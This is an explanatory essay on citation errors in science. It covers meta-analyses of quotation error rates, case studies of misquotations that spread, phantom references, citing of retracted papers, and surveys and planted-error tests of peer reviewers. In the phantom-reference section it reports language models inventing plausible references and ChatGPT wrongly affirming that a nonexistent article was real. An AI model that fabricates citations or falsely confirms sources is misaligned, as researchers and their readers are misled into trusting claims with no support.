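The 2025 review by Baethge and Jergas is the largest summary of this work. It combines 46 studies from 14 countries, covering 32,074 quotations or references published between 1984 and 2022. The overall error rate was 16.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). Major errors made up 8.0 per cent of quotations, minor errors 7.8 per cent and secondary citations 5.3 per cent. These don't add up to the total because only 36 studies separated major from minor errors and only 18 counted secondary citations. At these rates, an article that cites its sources fifty times would contain eight or nine errors, and in about four of them the source would not support the claim at all.

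Few of the errors are trivial to the papers that contain them. In an earlier study, Baethge rated 21 per cent of wrong quotations as highly important to the citing paper's message and 74 per cent as moderately important. The review found little firm evidence on whether such errors do much damage to medicine.

The error rate has not clearly improved. The fitted trend is almost flat, with a slope of −0.002 a year in the log-odds of an error and a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.02. From a starting rate of 16.9 per cent, that interval allows anything from a fall to about 13 per cent over a decade to a rise to about 20 per cent, so a slow change cannot be ruled out. But over these four decades, typical papers that once required a trip to the library became available in a few clicks. If inconvenience had been the main reason for misquotation, the rate should have dropped, unless something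 else, such as pressure to publish faster, was pushing it up.

Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, had somewhat fewer errors. The correlation was weak (−0.25), so impact factor accounts for well under a tenth of the variation in error rates. Surgical and non-surgical specialties had similar total error rates, and most studies that looked for a link between errors and the length of the reference list found none.

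### Why the audits disagree

Error rates vary widely between audits. The 2015 review included one audit with a rate of 6.7 per cent and another with 83 per cent. The confidence interval around the average of 16.9 per cent doesn't show this spread, because it measures uncertainty about the average, which shrinks as studies accumulate. The *prediction interval*, where the rate in a new study would probably fall, runs from 5 to 46 per cent.

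The interval is wide because error rates differ between studies. In the model, the logarithm of the odds of an error varies across studies with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a study one standard deviation above or below the average has twice or half the average odds. The average is about one wrong quotation to five right ones. Moving two standard deviations from it multiplies or divides those odds by slightly more than four, which gives the two ends of the interval. The 16.9 per cent figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two for a particular journal or field.

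Some of the variation reflects real differences between journals. Mogull compares two audits of orthopaedic journals, done about two years apart with similar methods, that found error rates of 34.2 and 17.9 per cent. The rates for the two journals in both audits barely changed, going from 22.8 to 20.0 per cent and from 15.8 to 16.2 per cent. Most of the gap may therefore come from which other journals each audit included.

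The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) had life sciences students examine 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited papers and found errors in 39 per cent. But that figure includes secondary citations of every kind, not just citations of review articles, as well as citations too vague to tell what the source was supposed to support.

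Reported error rates also differ because audits use different denominators. A paper often cites the same source more than once, so an audit can divide its errors by the number of references or by the number of times the text cites them. If an audit samples 100 references that are cited 156 times in all, and counts 25 of those citations as wrong, it could report a rate of 25 per cent or 16 per cent. The first isn't a true percentage, since one reference can produce several errors.

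Baethge and Jergas found an average of 156 quotations per 100 references in the studies that counted both. For another 22 studies, which gave only the number of references, they multiplied that number by 1.56 to estimate the number of quotations. After this adjustment, those 22 studies had an average error rate of 12.7 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for the 24 that needed no adjustment.

If the adjustment were right, the two groups' rates should be closer together. Multiplying 12.7 by 1.56 to undo it gives about 20 per cent, which is much nearer to 21.5. Some of the 22 studies probably judged only one quotation per reference, which would make the number of references their correct denominator. Mogull looked at how ten such studies chose among several quotations of the same source. Four recorded the worst error, one the mildest and one the first quotation, while four didn't explain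 their choice. Recording the worst error inflates the rate, so some downward adjustment is reasonable, but dividing by 1.56 is probably too much. Baethge and Jergas think their figures are more likely too low than too high. The true average for medicine may be closer to one in five than one in six.

The denominator also explains an apparent fall in the error rate. The 2015 review put the total error rate at 25.4 per cent, and the 2025 review by the same two researchers put it at 16.9. When they applied the new method to the 28 older studies alone, they got 17.0 per cent. Nearly all of the fall is therefore due to the change in method rather than to medical authors becoming more accurate.

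Mogull had already made a similar correction. He restricted his main analysis to 15 studies meant to represent original research articles in medicine as a whole or in one specialty. He then removed secondary citations from the error counts wherever the data allowed, and divided by the actual or estimated number of quotations. This lowered the error rate from 24.1 per hundred references to 14.5 per hundred quotations. Almost two-thirds of the remaining errors were major, so about 9 per cent of all quotations had a major error. Secondary citations accounted for another 10.4 per cent in the seven studies that reported them. The studies he used overlap heavily with those in the other reviews, so his result checks their arithmetic more than it adds independent evidence.

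### Outside medicine

The most prestigious general science journals did no better. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations, drawn equally from *Science*, *Nature*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and two sister journals, and found an error rate of 25 per cent. But about half of the errors, 12.9 per cent of all citations, were claims that no outside source could have supported, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020). For example, some papers replaced their methods section with a statement that the researchers had followed another paper's methods, which the other paper can't confirm. The source failed to support the claim in 8.5 per cent of citations and supported it only in part in another 3.6 per cent. Together, these 12.1 per cent are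 the closest match to what medical auditors count.

Lazonder and Janssen examined 500 education research articles from 244 journals. According to Radboud University's *Educational researchers quite good at citing each other*, 15 per cent of the references were wrong in substance, and half of the errors were minor. A journal's impact factor made no difference to the error rate, and in medicine it was also a poor predictor.

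All these studies rely on outsiders to judge what a source says. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, asked the people who wrote the sources. They collected citations from open-access journals, emailed each cited paper's corresponding author, and showed them a paragraph that cited their work. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6 per cent disagreed that the citation was appropriate. The rate ranged from 13.1 per cent in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4 per cent in engineering, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Wakeling and colleagues suggest that much of the variation between earlier studies may come from their methods rather than the disciplines.

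On a separate question, 62.4 per cent said their article fully supported the claim and 29.5 per cent said it partially supported it. Another 6.5 per cent said their article was unrelated to the claim, and 1.6 per cent said it contradicted the claim. One respondent thought the citing authors had chosen the paper only because its title contained the word "transporter".

Only about 2 per cent of the nearly 128,000 people invited to take the survey did so, perhaps because spam filters blocked many of the emails, and authors with a grievance may have been more willing to reply. "Appropriate" is a looser standard than "accurate", since 43.7 per cent of the respondents who felt that a citation oversimplified their work still considered it appropriate.

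Despite these differences in method, the rates of serious error are remarkably similar:

| Source | Evidence | All errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | 46 audits in medicine | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Mogull | 15 audits of medical research articles | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Smith and Cumberledge | 250 citations in general science journals | 25% | 8.5% |
| Radboud University | 500 articles in education research | 15% | about 7.5% |
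| Wakeling and colleagues | 2,648 cited authors, all fields | 16.6% | 8.1% |

For the science journals, the last column counts only claims that the source failed to support. For the survey, it combines the "unrelated" and "contradicts" answers. Some of the similarity between the figures in this column must be luck, because the prediction interval for major errors in medicine runs from 2 to 26 per cent. But the similarity suggests that the totals differ largely because auditors disagree about minor errors, and that about one citation in twelve, in medicine and elsewhere, has no real support in its source.

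### What an error rate reveals about checking

These figures don't measure how diligently authors check their sources. Five claims in six could match their sources without most authors having checked them, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that authors check a share *r* of their citations against the source, and that a checked citation is always right. All the errors must then be among the unchecked citations, so the error rate among those is

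0.169/(1 − *r*)

The misprint studies put the consultation rate at about 0.2 for famous physics papers and 0.33 for a whole physics journal. Those figures describe where authors got the bibliographic details, so using them for *r* is only an illustration. The error rate among unchecked citations is about 21 per cent if *r* is 0.2 and about 25 per cent if *r* is 0.33, so at least three in four unchecked citations would still be right.

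An observed error rate of 16.9 per cent is therefore compatible with very different amounts of checking. If authors checked none of their citations, 16.9 per cent of unchecked citations would be wrong. If they checked 83 per cent, nearly all the unchecked ones would have to be wrong, which is hard to believe, but the error rate alone cannot rule it out. The fact that most citations are accurate therefore does not prove that authors check their sources.

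Unchecked citations are usually right, partly because authors can learn what a source says without reading it in full. They may know a famous result from lectures, have read the abstract, or be repeating what a careful colleague wrote about the paper. Many claims also need little support from the source. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 47 per cent of the citations merely gave background, and a title is often enough to show that a paper belongs in a sentence such as "several studies have examined sleep in nurses". The accuracy of an unchecked citation depends on where the author got the claim.

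Citations can be wrong even when the author has checked the source. Baethge and Jergas point out that authors can misinterpret a source they have read, make slips under time pressure, or revise a sentence and leave the old reference attached. In the education study, authors even misquoted their own earlier work, though these errors were less serious than errors in citing other people. At the raters' kappa of 0.73, two experts who both have the source open would still disagree about roughly one claim in thirteen.

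A paper by Sarol and colleagues about this problem contains an example of it. They write that the 2015 review found a quotation error in 25.4 per cent of medical articles, but the review gives that figure for references. The difference is large, because at that rate an article with dozens of references would very probably contain at least one error. They may have read the review closely and compressed its finding too far, or taken the number from somewhere else, and a reader can't tell which from the mistake alone.

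Allowing for such mistakes changes the calculation less than one might expect. If a share *c* of checked citations is wrong, the error rate among unchecked ones becomes

(0.169 − *rc*)/(1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.33 and *c* at 0.1, about 20 per cent of unchecked citations would be wrong, instead of 25. People who checked would have made some of the errors, so the unchecked citations must be more accurate than before, which makes it even harder to infer checking from accuracy. Starting from the higher rate of 21.5 per cent, with *r* at 0.33 and no errors among checked citations, raises the share of unchecked citations that are wrong to about 32 per cent, but two in three would still be right.

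Authors probably don't choose at random which sources to check. They may cite from memory when they are sure of a claim and look up the source only when they have doubts. The unchecked citations would then be the easy cases, and their accuracy would be a poor guide to how often authors would be right if they also stopped checking the claims they were unsure of.

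## How unchecked claims spread from paper to paper

Audits count each wrong citation separately, so they don't show how a mistake spreads when one author relies on another's error and later authors rely on both. To trace that spread, researchers have to follow a single source or claim through the papers that cite it. Those who have done this found errors that dozens or hundreds of authors repeated.

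### A critique cited as an endorsement

Researchers writing a systematic review gather all the studies on a medical question and usually rate the quality of each. For observational studies, many use the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, which awards up to nine points. In a 2010 commentary, the epidemiologist Andreas Stang called the scale unacceptable for this purpose and warned that it "may produce highly arbitrary results". By December 2016, other papers had cited the commentary 1,250 times.

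Stang, Jonas and Poole (2018), in *Case study in major quotation errors*, read a random sample of 100 of those papers. Two did not cite the commentary, one was a plan for a future review and one was itself a commentary. The other 96 were systematic reviews, and 94 of them (98 per cent) cited Stang in support of the scale he had rejected. One of the remaining two also cited him in support of the scale in its methods section, then cited him on the scale's limitations in its discussion. By comparison, about 8 per cent of quotations in medicine generally contain a major error.

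Eighteen of the 94 reviews gave a further reference for the scale, but only nine of those cited its developers' report. One cited a famous statistics paper published at least ten years before the scale existed.

Stang and colleagues suspect that the commentary was the easiest thing to cite. The scale's developers had published it only on a web page, so an author who wanted a journal reference for it could search PubMed and find Stang's commentary. Its title included the phrase "critical evaluation", which can mean a neutral assessment. The PubMed entry had no abstract, so readers had to open the three-page paper to learn his verdict.

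Authors probably also copied the reference from one another, though this is hard to detect. By October 2017, 1,856 articles had cited the commentary, but they cited one another only 486 times, so at least 1,370 of them cited none of the others. Their authors either found the commentary themselves or copied the reference from a paper they did not credit. Auditors class about 5 per cent of medical quotations as secondary citations, but that figure probably includes few cases of uncredited copying, because the citing paper shows no sign of it.

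The error survived even though a prominent article got it right. Nine of the 1,856 articles were each cited by at least six others in the group. The most cited of them, with 26 citations, was the only one to quote the commentary directly and correctly.

The 98 per cent figure covers only people who cited the commentary, not everyone who found it. An author who read it might well have dropped the scale or cited something else, and so would not be in the sample. The sample is strong evidence that those who cited Stang as a supporter had not read him, but we can't tell from it how many other authors checked.

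### A belief about a muscle disease

A claim can also gain acceptance when authors cite real evidence selectively. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this belief, which used 675 citations to support their statements.

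He then compared ten papers that reported relevant experiments. Four, all from one laboratory, found the protein in patients' muscle fibres, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of the six, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten papers.

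Greenberg calls this *citation bias*, the systematic ignoring of papers that conflict with a claim. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain it, because two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones. Differences in quality don't seem to explain it either, because Greenberg found major technical weaknesses in the supportive papers, and nobody had published a criticism of the neglected ones.

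His second term, *amplification*, means expanding a belief by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. He measured this by counting citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another. Suppose a review cites four experiments and 30 later papers cite the review. Those 34 citations create 120 two-step paths from a later paper to an experiment, although nobody has done a new experiment.

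Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths, or chains of citations, grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had only 21 citations and 28 paths. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 per cent of all paths, compared with 8 per cent for four other papers chosen at random. Path counts multiply so quickly that the total is a poor measure of how many people were misled. The concentration of paths is more informative, because it means most later authors could trace the belief back to its evidence only through one group's reviews.

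Greenberg's third distortion is *invention*, in which citation itself creates a fact. It takes several forms:

- In *citation transmutation*, a hypothesis becomes a fact as authors repeat it. One early paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage.
- A *dead end citation* leads to a paper that doesn't address the claim. Of 37 citations supporting the idea that amyloid comes first, nine led to papers with nothing on the order of events.
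- *Citation diversion* changes what a source means. One study found no amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation.
- *Back door invention* presents brief conference abstracts as full papers, so that a claim seems to rest on published methods and data. Greenberg found 17 such citations.

Dead end citations and citation diversion are quotation errors, which an auditor could catch by reading the cited source. Citation bias is harder to catch because every citation in a biased paper can be accurate, so a reader has to know which papers are missing from the reference list.

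Greenberg used a simulation to test the effect of bias. He altered the supportive statements so that they also acknowledged the critical work available at the time, then ranked the papers with the kind of algorithm that search engines use to find authoritative web pages. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities. He also obtained nine funded grant proposals that mentioned the belief and found bias or invention in eight.

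He did not test the belief experimentally, so his results show only that its acceptance went beyond the evidence. The classification also depends on one person's reading of the papers, though a colleague checked 17 per cent of them, including all those with experimental data.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in research on an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Only two of the citations in 51 follow-up studies were to a paper that questioned whether the operation works. The review calls the rest a "feeding frenzy" of citation among believers, so it is hardly neutral, but its count is easy to verify.

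### Five sentences about addiction

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had records of 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics, according to a *BMJ* editorial by Becker. They reported four cases of addiction and concluded that addiction is "rare in medical patients with no history of addiction" (reprinted in Consumerist's *These 101 Words May Have Pushed Opioids Into Dangerous Popularity*, 2017).

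In a 2017 analysis in the same journal, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues looked up every citation of the letter and found 608. In 439 of them (72 per cent), the citing authors used the letter as evidence that addiction is rare in patients who take opioids, and in 491 (81 per cent) they left out that Porter and Jick's patients were in hospital. The Association of Health Care Journalists notes in *A cautionary tale* that citations more than doubled in 1996, when the opioid painkiller OxyContin reached the market.

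The omission matters because doctors were deciding whether to prescribe opioids for chronic pain, and patients with chronic pain may take the drugs at home for months or years. Porter and Jick's patients received them during brief hospital stays, as WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* explains. An author who cited the letter for "addiction is rare" could point to those words in the source, unlike those who cited Stang. Only someone who compared the patients in the letter with the patients in the new paper would have seen the problem.

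Even journalists writing about the misuse of the letter misreported it. Inverse summarized it as a claim about patients with chronic pain, but the letter doesn't mention them. The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* describes nearly 40,000 patients who received powerful painkillers. If only a third of them did, the four cases of addiction came from about 13,000 people, and the rate was three times as high as the article implies.

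Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. Citation counts alone can't establish that, because they don't record what doctors read or why they prescribed. OxyContin's manufacturer was also misleading doctors directly, and pleaded guilty to federal charges for doing so in 2007. The timing of the increase in citations suggests that the new market for opioids also created a demand for reassuring references.

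### References to works that never existed

Invented references can spread too, and did before anyone used language models to write papers. The Dutch statistician Pieter Kroonenberg found one in a journal's instructions to authors. It listed "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer and two colleagues, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Neither the article nor the journal exists. The publisher Elsevier had made up the entry to show authors how to format a reference.

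*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) found 398 papers that cited an article that does not exist. Nearly 90 per cent were conference papers, and about two-thirds of those were in Procedia, an Elsevier series. This implies that about 240 of the nearly 85,000 papers in the series, or 0.3 per cent, cited the article. Conferences gave authors a template to type over, with the made-up entry in its reference list, and some authors forgot to delete it. Most therefore copied the reference from a template rather than from other papers, and probably never believed that the article existed.

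Some papers nevertheless used it as evidence. Harzing and Kroonenberg obtained 12 of the 20 most cited papers that listed the reference, and eight of the 12 cited it for a statement on an unrelated subject. Harzing suspects that the typesetting software may have had a bug and that numbered references are partly to blame, since a stray entry is hard to notice when the text shows only a number. In *The “phantom reference”* (2017), several of the citing authors told Retraction Watch that they had made a mistake, and one thought the entry had replaced a similar-looking one.

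Newspapers in several countries reported the story. Two years later, Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, counted more than 500 citations. Yearly citations had fallen, largely because Elsevier had stopped publishing the two conference series that produced most of them, but citations in journal articles had held fairly steady.

A more recent phantom reference probably came from AI. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes handling a submission as a journal editor and finding a reference to "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 article attributed to him that he had never written. Online, he found the same title with a different journal, a different year and Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. He does study these subjects, has published in the journal that the manuscript named and has written with Piattoeva, so the reference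 combines real details, as language models often do.

By late 2025, Google Scholar listed 43 citations of the Williamson and Piattoeva version. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, warns that this doesn't prove AI invented the reference. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although they appeared in such poor outlets that the dates may be wrong. The two versions give different journals and years, which suggests that a language model generated the reference more than once and that authors did not simply copy it from one another.

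Google Scholar helps references to non-existent papers spread. When an entry in a reference list matches no document, Google Scholar may create a record from the entry alone, with a title, authors and a citation count. This is useful for books and other works that are not online, but it also adds made-up articles to the search index, where people can find and cite them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) finds a growing number of these records. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes another non-existent paper that had both a record and citations, and points out that an author may import such a record with a reference manager without using AI.

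Searching the web can also give false confirmation. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson and Piattoeva article, it answered that the article was real and linked to a journal's web page. That page belonged to a paper that had cited the same nonexistent article. Checking that a source exists is therefore reliable only if it leads to the work itself or to a record from its publisher.

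### How far retractions reach

A retraction is the most formal correction available. The journal announces that readers should no longer rely on a paper, and databases such as PubMed mark the entry. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined citations of retracted biomedical papers, starting the year after retraction. Of the 13,252 citing sentences or table entries they found, only 722 (5.4 per cent) acknowledged the retraction.

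Hsiao and Schneider searched for words such as "retracted" in the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side, and for citations of the retraction notice. They may have missed a few acknowledgements, but most earlier studies, many of them small, found similar rates. A citation that doesn't acknowledge the retraction can be harmless, since an author may mention a paper only in passing. But authors cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles before and after retraction, which suggests they used them for the same purposes.

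*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 30 per cent of the retracted papers with citations were cited more after retraction than before. This is less serious than it sounds, because a paper retracted early has more years afterwards to collect citations. More than half of the papers in Hsiao and Schneider's collection were retracted within two years of publication.

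Publicity makes a large difference to whether citing works mention a retraction. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism is perhaps the most notorious retracted paper in medicine, and few others become as famous. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38 per cent of the works that cited it between 2005 and 2010 mentioned that it had been partly retracted. After the full retraction in 2010, the share rose to 72 per cent for 2011 to 2018.

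Authors can also miss a retraction because they are reading an unmarked copy. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that only 98 of 120 retracted papers were clearly labelled as retracted in at least one public version. Other authors never see the retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case in which researchers examined 161 citations to papers that had used a retracted paper's methods or results. In 23 of those citations, the citing authors relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so even a perfect label on that paper would not have warned their readers.

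### Why repetition looks like evidence

Except in the Van der Geer mix-ups, each source that authors used as evidence in these cases seemed to say what they expected. People who had already decided to use the Newcastle–Ottawa scale assumed that a paper about it would support it. Williamson's phantom article had a title that an author writing on schools and data would hope to find. Authors have little reason to doubt a reference that seems to support their point, so errors that agree with what a field already believes are the most likely to survive.

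Expectation affects memory as well. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop admits in *The psychology of experimental psychologists* that she used to cite three twin studies with similar results in talks on the genetics of language problems. For a year or two she forgot a fourth study that contradicted them, although she had collaborated with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

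Researchers may repeat an error even with the source open. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* describes a test question about statistical misconceptions from a 1986 book. The question compares two groups of 20 people and gives 18 degrees of freedom, a number used in judging the result. It should be 38, as students learn in introductory courses. Experts on statistical errors reproduced the question almost word for word in four publications between 2002 and 2018 without correcting the error. They were looking at how other people answered the question and had no reason to suspect the question itself.

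Once a claim is in print, each repetition seems to add support. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that authors who examine the evidence are four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. If three papers independently endorse the claim, the odds that it is true rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two of them just repeat the third, the odds are only 4 to 1. The reference list looks the same either way, so a reader who assumes the papers are independent will be far too confident when they aren't.

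Greenberg suggests that the amyloid belief was an *information cascade*, in which people accept the prevailing view over any private information they have because they see an advantage in doing so. A new researcher who trusts ten published papers is behaving sensibly, but repeating their claim in a new paper adds an eleventh that appears to support it. Researchers also have an incentive to repeat accepted claims, since a grant application needs a hypothesis based on the current literature, and it is easier to repeat an accepted hypothesis than to question it.

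Checking can stop a cascade only if other people hear about the result. An author who finds that a source doesn't support a claim will usually leave the claim out. This protects one paper but doesn't warn the next author, who sees only the citations from people who did not check. Researchers with negative results also tend to publish them once and move on, as Greenberg notes, because there is little more to say about not finding something. Supporters of the original claim have a reason to cite it in every paper they write.

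### Why these cases came to light

People traced these errors because something had already looked wrong. The reviews had misquoted Stang himself. Kroonenberg looked for the Van der Geer article because the name resembled that of a former colleague, and Williamson happened to be both the editor handling the manuscript and the supposed author of the phantom paper. Leung and colleagues examined the 1980 letter during an opioid epidemic. Nobody goes to the same trouble over an accurate citation, so we cannot tell from these counts how often an unchecked claim becomes accepted fact.

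A list of exposed errors could make the problem look more common than it is, since audits of randomly chosen citations usually find error rates far below 98 per cent. But such a list also omits errors that nobody has noticed, and an error that agrees with what everyone expects is especially likely to go unnoticed. Greenberg thinks that many biomedical beliefs may be information cascades, and that many of these rest on sound data. To find out what share do not, researchers would have to trace a random sample of claims back to their evidence. Greenberg had to search 766 papers to trace a single claim about muscle disease.

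## What authors and reviewers say they check, and what reviewers find in tests

Few people trace a claim back to its evidence as Greenberg did, but most authors say they check their own sources. Most reviewers admit that they skim the reference list or skip it. To find out what reviewers notice, researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers reported. In the best-known tests, the average reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the errors.

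### What authors say

*GhostCite* surveyed researchers about citations with a questionnaire posted on social media and emailed to 300 people picked at random from the programme committees and author lists of leading conferences. It received 97 responses, 94 of them valid. The respondents worked in branches of computing such as machine learning and network security. Nineteen were master's students and 13 were undergraduates. Fourteen respondents had never published a peer-reviewed paper. Nobody knows how many people saw the questionnaire, and those who worry about fake citations may have been more likely to fill it in.

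The headline figures are accurate, but some of them sound more dramatic than the questions behind them:

| Published figure | What the question asked | Answers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 86.7% always verify AI references | Whether respondents check a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool against an outside source | 65 of 75 AI users |
| 17.3% cite AI-suggested papers unread | Whether they had ever cited an AI-suggested paper without reading the full text | 13 of 75: 8 once or twice, 5 often |
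| 41.5% paste reference data unchecked | Whether they had ever pasted a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it | 39 of 94: 26 rarely, 13 often |
| 76.7% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly | Whether they explicitly check the reference section when reviewing | 23 of 30: 18 skim, 5 do not check |
| 74.5% consider peer review ineffective | Whether it catches errors in the bibliographic details of references | 70 of 94 |

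The first figure probably overstates how many people check. The question went to everyone who uses AI for research, but 25 of the 75 said elsewhere that they don't use LLMs to find references. Only ten of the 75 gave an answer other than "always", so at least 15 of the 65 who answered "always" don't use LLMs this way and were probably describing what they would do.

The third figure covers anyone who had ever pasted an unchecked entry, and only 14 per cent said they did so often. However, 53 of the 94 agreed that they verify every field of every entry they import, down to the page numbers, which is hard to believe of so many people.

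*GhostCite* treats the gap between the 87 and 42 per cent figures as a sign that respondents exaggerate their diligence. They may well exaggerate, but both answers could be true. An author can search Google Scholar to confirm that a paper exists, then click the "Cite" button and paste whatever it supplies. Of the 84 people who answered a question about where they get bibliographic details, 61 named that button as their main source.

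This habit lets reference errors through even when the author has confirmed the cited work exists. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cite a 2020 paper on a method called AugMix with a title that adds "under data shift" and leaves out "data processing". *GhostCite* suggests the wrong title came from the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews. *sciwrite-lint* describes this repeated citation as fabricated, but the AugMix paper is real and only the cited title is wrong.

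The survey also asked how often respondents verify that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it. Of 84 respondents, 48 (57 per cent) said "every single time", 20 said most of the time, 14 said only for critical claims and two said rarely. Yet 38 of the 84 said they would cite a paper based on its abstract or title if they could not get the full text.

If these answers were true of authors in general, it would be hard to explain why quotation errors are so common. Suppose that "most of the time" means three-quarters of citations, "only for critical claims" means a quarter and "rarely" means none. Authors would then check about 79 per cent of their citations. If checked citations were always right, about four in five unchecked ones would have to be wrong to produce the 16.9 per cent error rate in medicine. Even if a tenth of the checked ones were wrong, over 40 per cent of the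 unchecked ones would have to be wrong too. Computing researchers may be more careful than medical ones, but a simpler explanation is that many people overstate how often they check, or count a glance at the abstract as checking.

For *Literature practices*, Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019) surveyed researchers about how they select, read and cite sources. According to Mindwise, more than three-quarters admitted to reading only parts of papers they cited. Some also used secondary citations. Klitzing and colleagues found no clear relationship between these habits and academic experience, so there is little reason to expect researchers to drop them as they gain experience.

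Reading part of a paper is very different from not opening it. Someone who cites a paper for its method of measuring sleep may need only the methods section. But selective readers can miss a limitation in the discussion or a result that contradicts the abstract. The admission is hard to reconcile with the *GhostCite* survey, in which 62 of 75 AI users said they had never cited an AI-suggested paper without reading it in full, though some of those 62 presumably never cite AI-suggested papers.

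Teplitskiy and colleagues found in a survey that authors know highly cited works slightly better than obscure ones. But *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong*, which presents preliminary findings from a survey of thousands of authors, reports the opposite. The second result fits the misprint model better.

### What reviewers say

Only seven of the 30 reviewers who answered the *GhostCite* survey said they check the reference section carefully. The true share who skim or skip it could be anywhere from about 59 to 88 per cent, given the sampling error alone in such a small group. The reviewers' answers are more believable than the authors' because they are unflattering. If reviewers also overstate how carefully they check, the true share who skim or skip references is higher than the survey suggests.

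In the *GhostCite* survey, 28 of the reviewers who look at the references said they look for missing related work, and only ten said they check whether the cited papers exist. Two said they frequently click on a DOI to verify that a paper exists, while 15 said they rarely or never do.

Perhaps for this reason, 24 of the 30 had never suspected that a submission contained fake references. But an editor of a political economy journal, who screens reference lists with plagiarism-detection software, told Nature that she had rejected 25 per cent of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. Her field is not computing, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a reviewer who has never suspected a fake reference may still have missed several.

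Researchers quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* say that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error, "confirming that reference verification is not standard in peer review". The error rate doesn't confirm this, because reviewers could routinely check references and still miss some errors. The reviewers' own answers are better evidence for the same conclusion, although the sample is small.

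Reviewers are usually unpaid, and *GhostCite* argues that verifying the 30 to 50 references in a typical paper would ask too much of them. That depends on the kind of check. Checking only that each reference exists, at about a minute each, would take 30 to 50 minutes, which is a lot to add to an unpaid task but feasible. Difficult references take longer: the *GhostCite* team needed 16 people and about a month to go through 2,530 that its software could not match, or about 158 per person. Checking that every source supports the claim it is cited for would take a reviewer days, which no journal could reasonably expect.

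Reviewers also get little encouragement to do either check. The general rules from ICMJE and COPE include neither, and more specialised advice focuses on other things. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, for example, gives reviewers a mnemonic for the main sources of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients they lost track of.

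### Errors planted in manuscripts

Researchers who plant errors in a manuscript can directly calculate the share a reviewer finds, but whether anyone removes those errors depends on the editor and the author.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted. They sent the altered paper to 420 of the journal's reviewers and received 221 reports. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses.

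The study mainly tested whether anonymity affects reviewing. Some reviewers saw the authors' names and others did not, and some had to sign their reports. The groups' averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1, and there were no statistically significant differences in how much they found, even when reviewers had to sign.

The largest test was a later trial at the same journal, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The researchers took three published randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Reviewers from any medical specialty could follow the topics. Two researchers, who did not know which reviewers had received training, independently counted the major errors noted in each review, and their counts agreed closely.

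About 600 reviewers entered the trial, and between 418 and 522 of them assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29, 30 and 33 per cent. The error they caught most often was biased randomisation, which undermines the whole comparison between treatments. More than 60 per cent of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others.

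Between the first and second papers, one group of reviewers attended a full day of training and another received a package to study at home. The control group got no training. They then found these average numbers of major errors:

| Paper | No training | Training day | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
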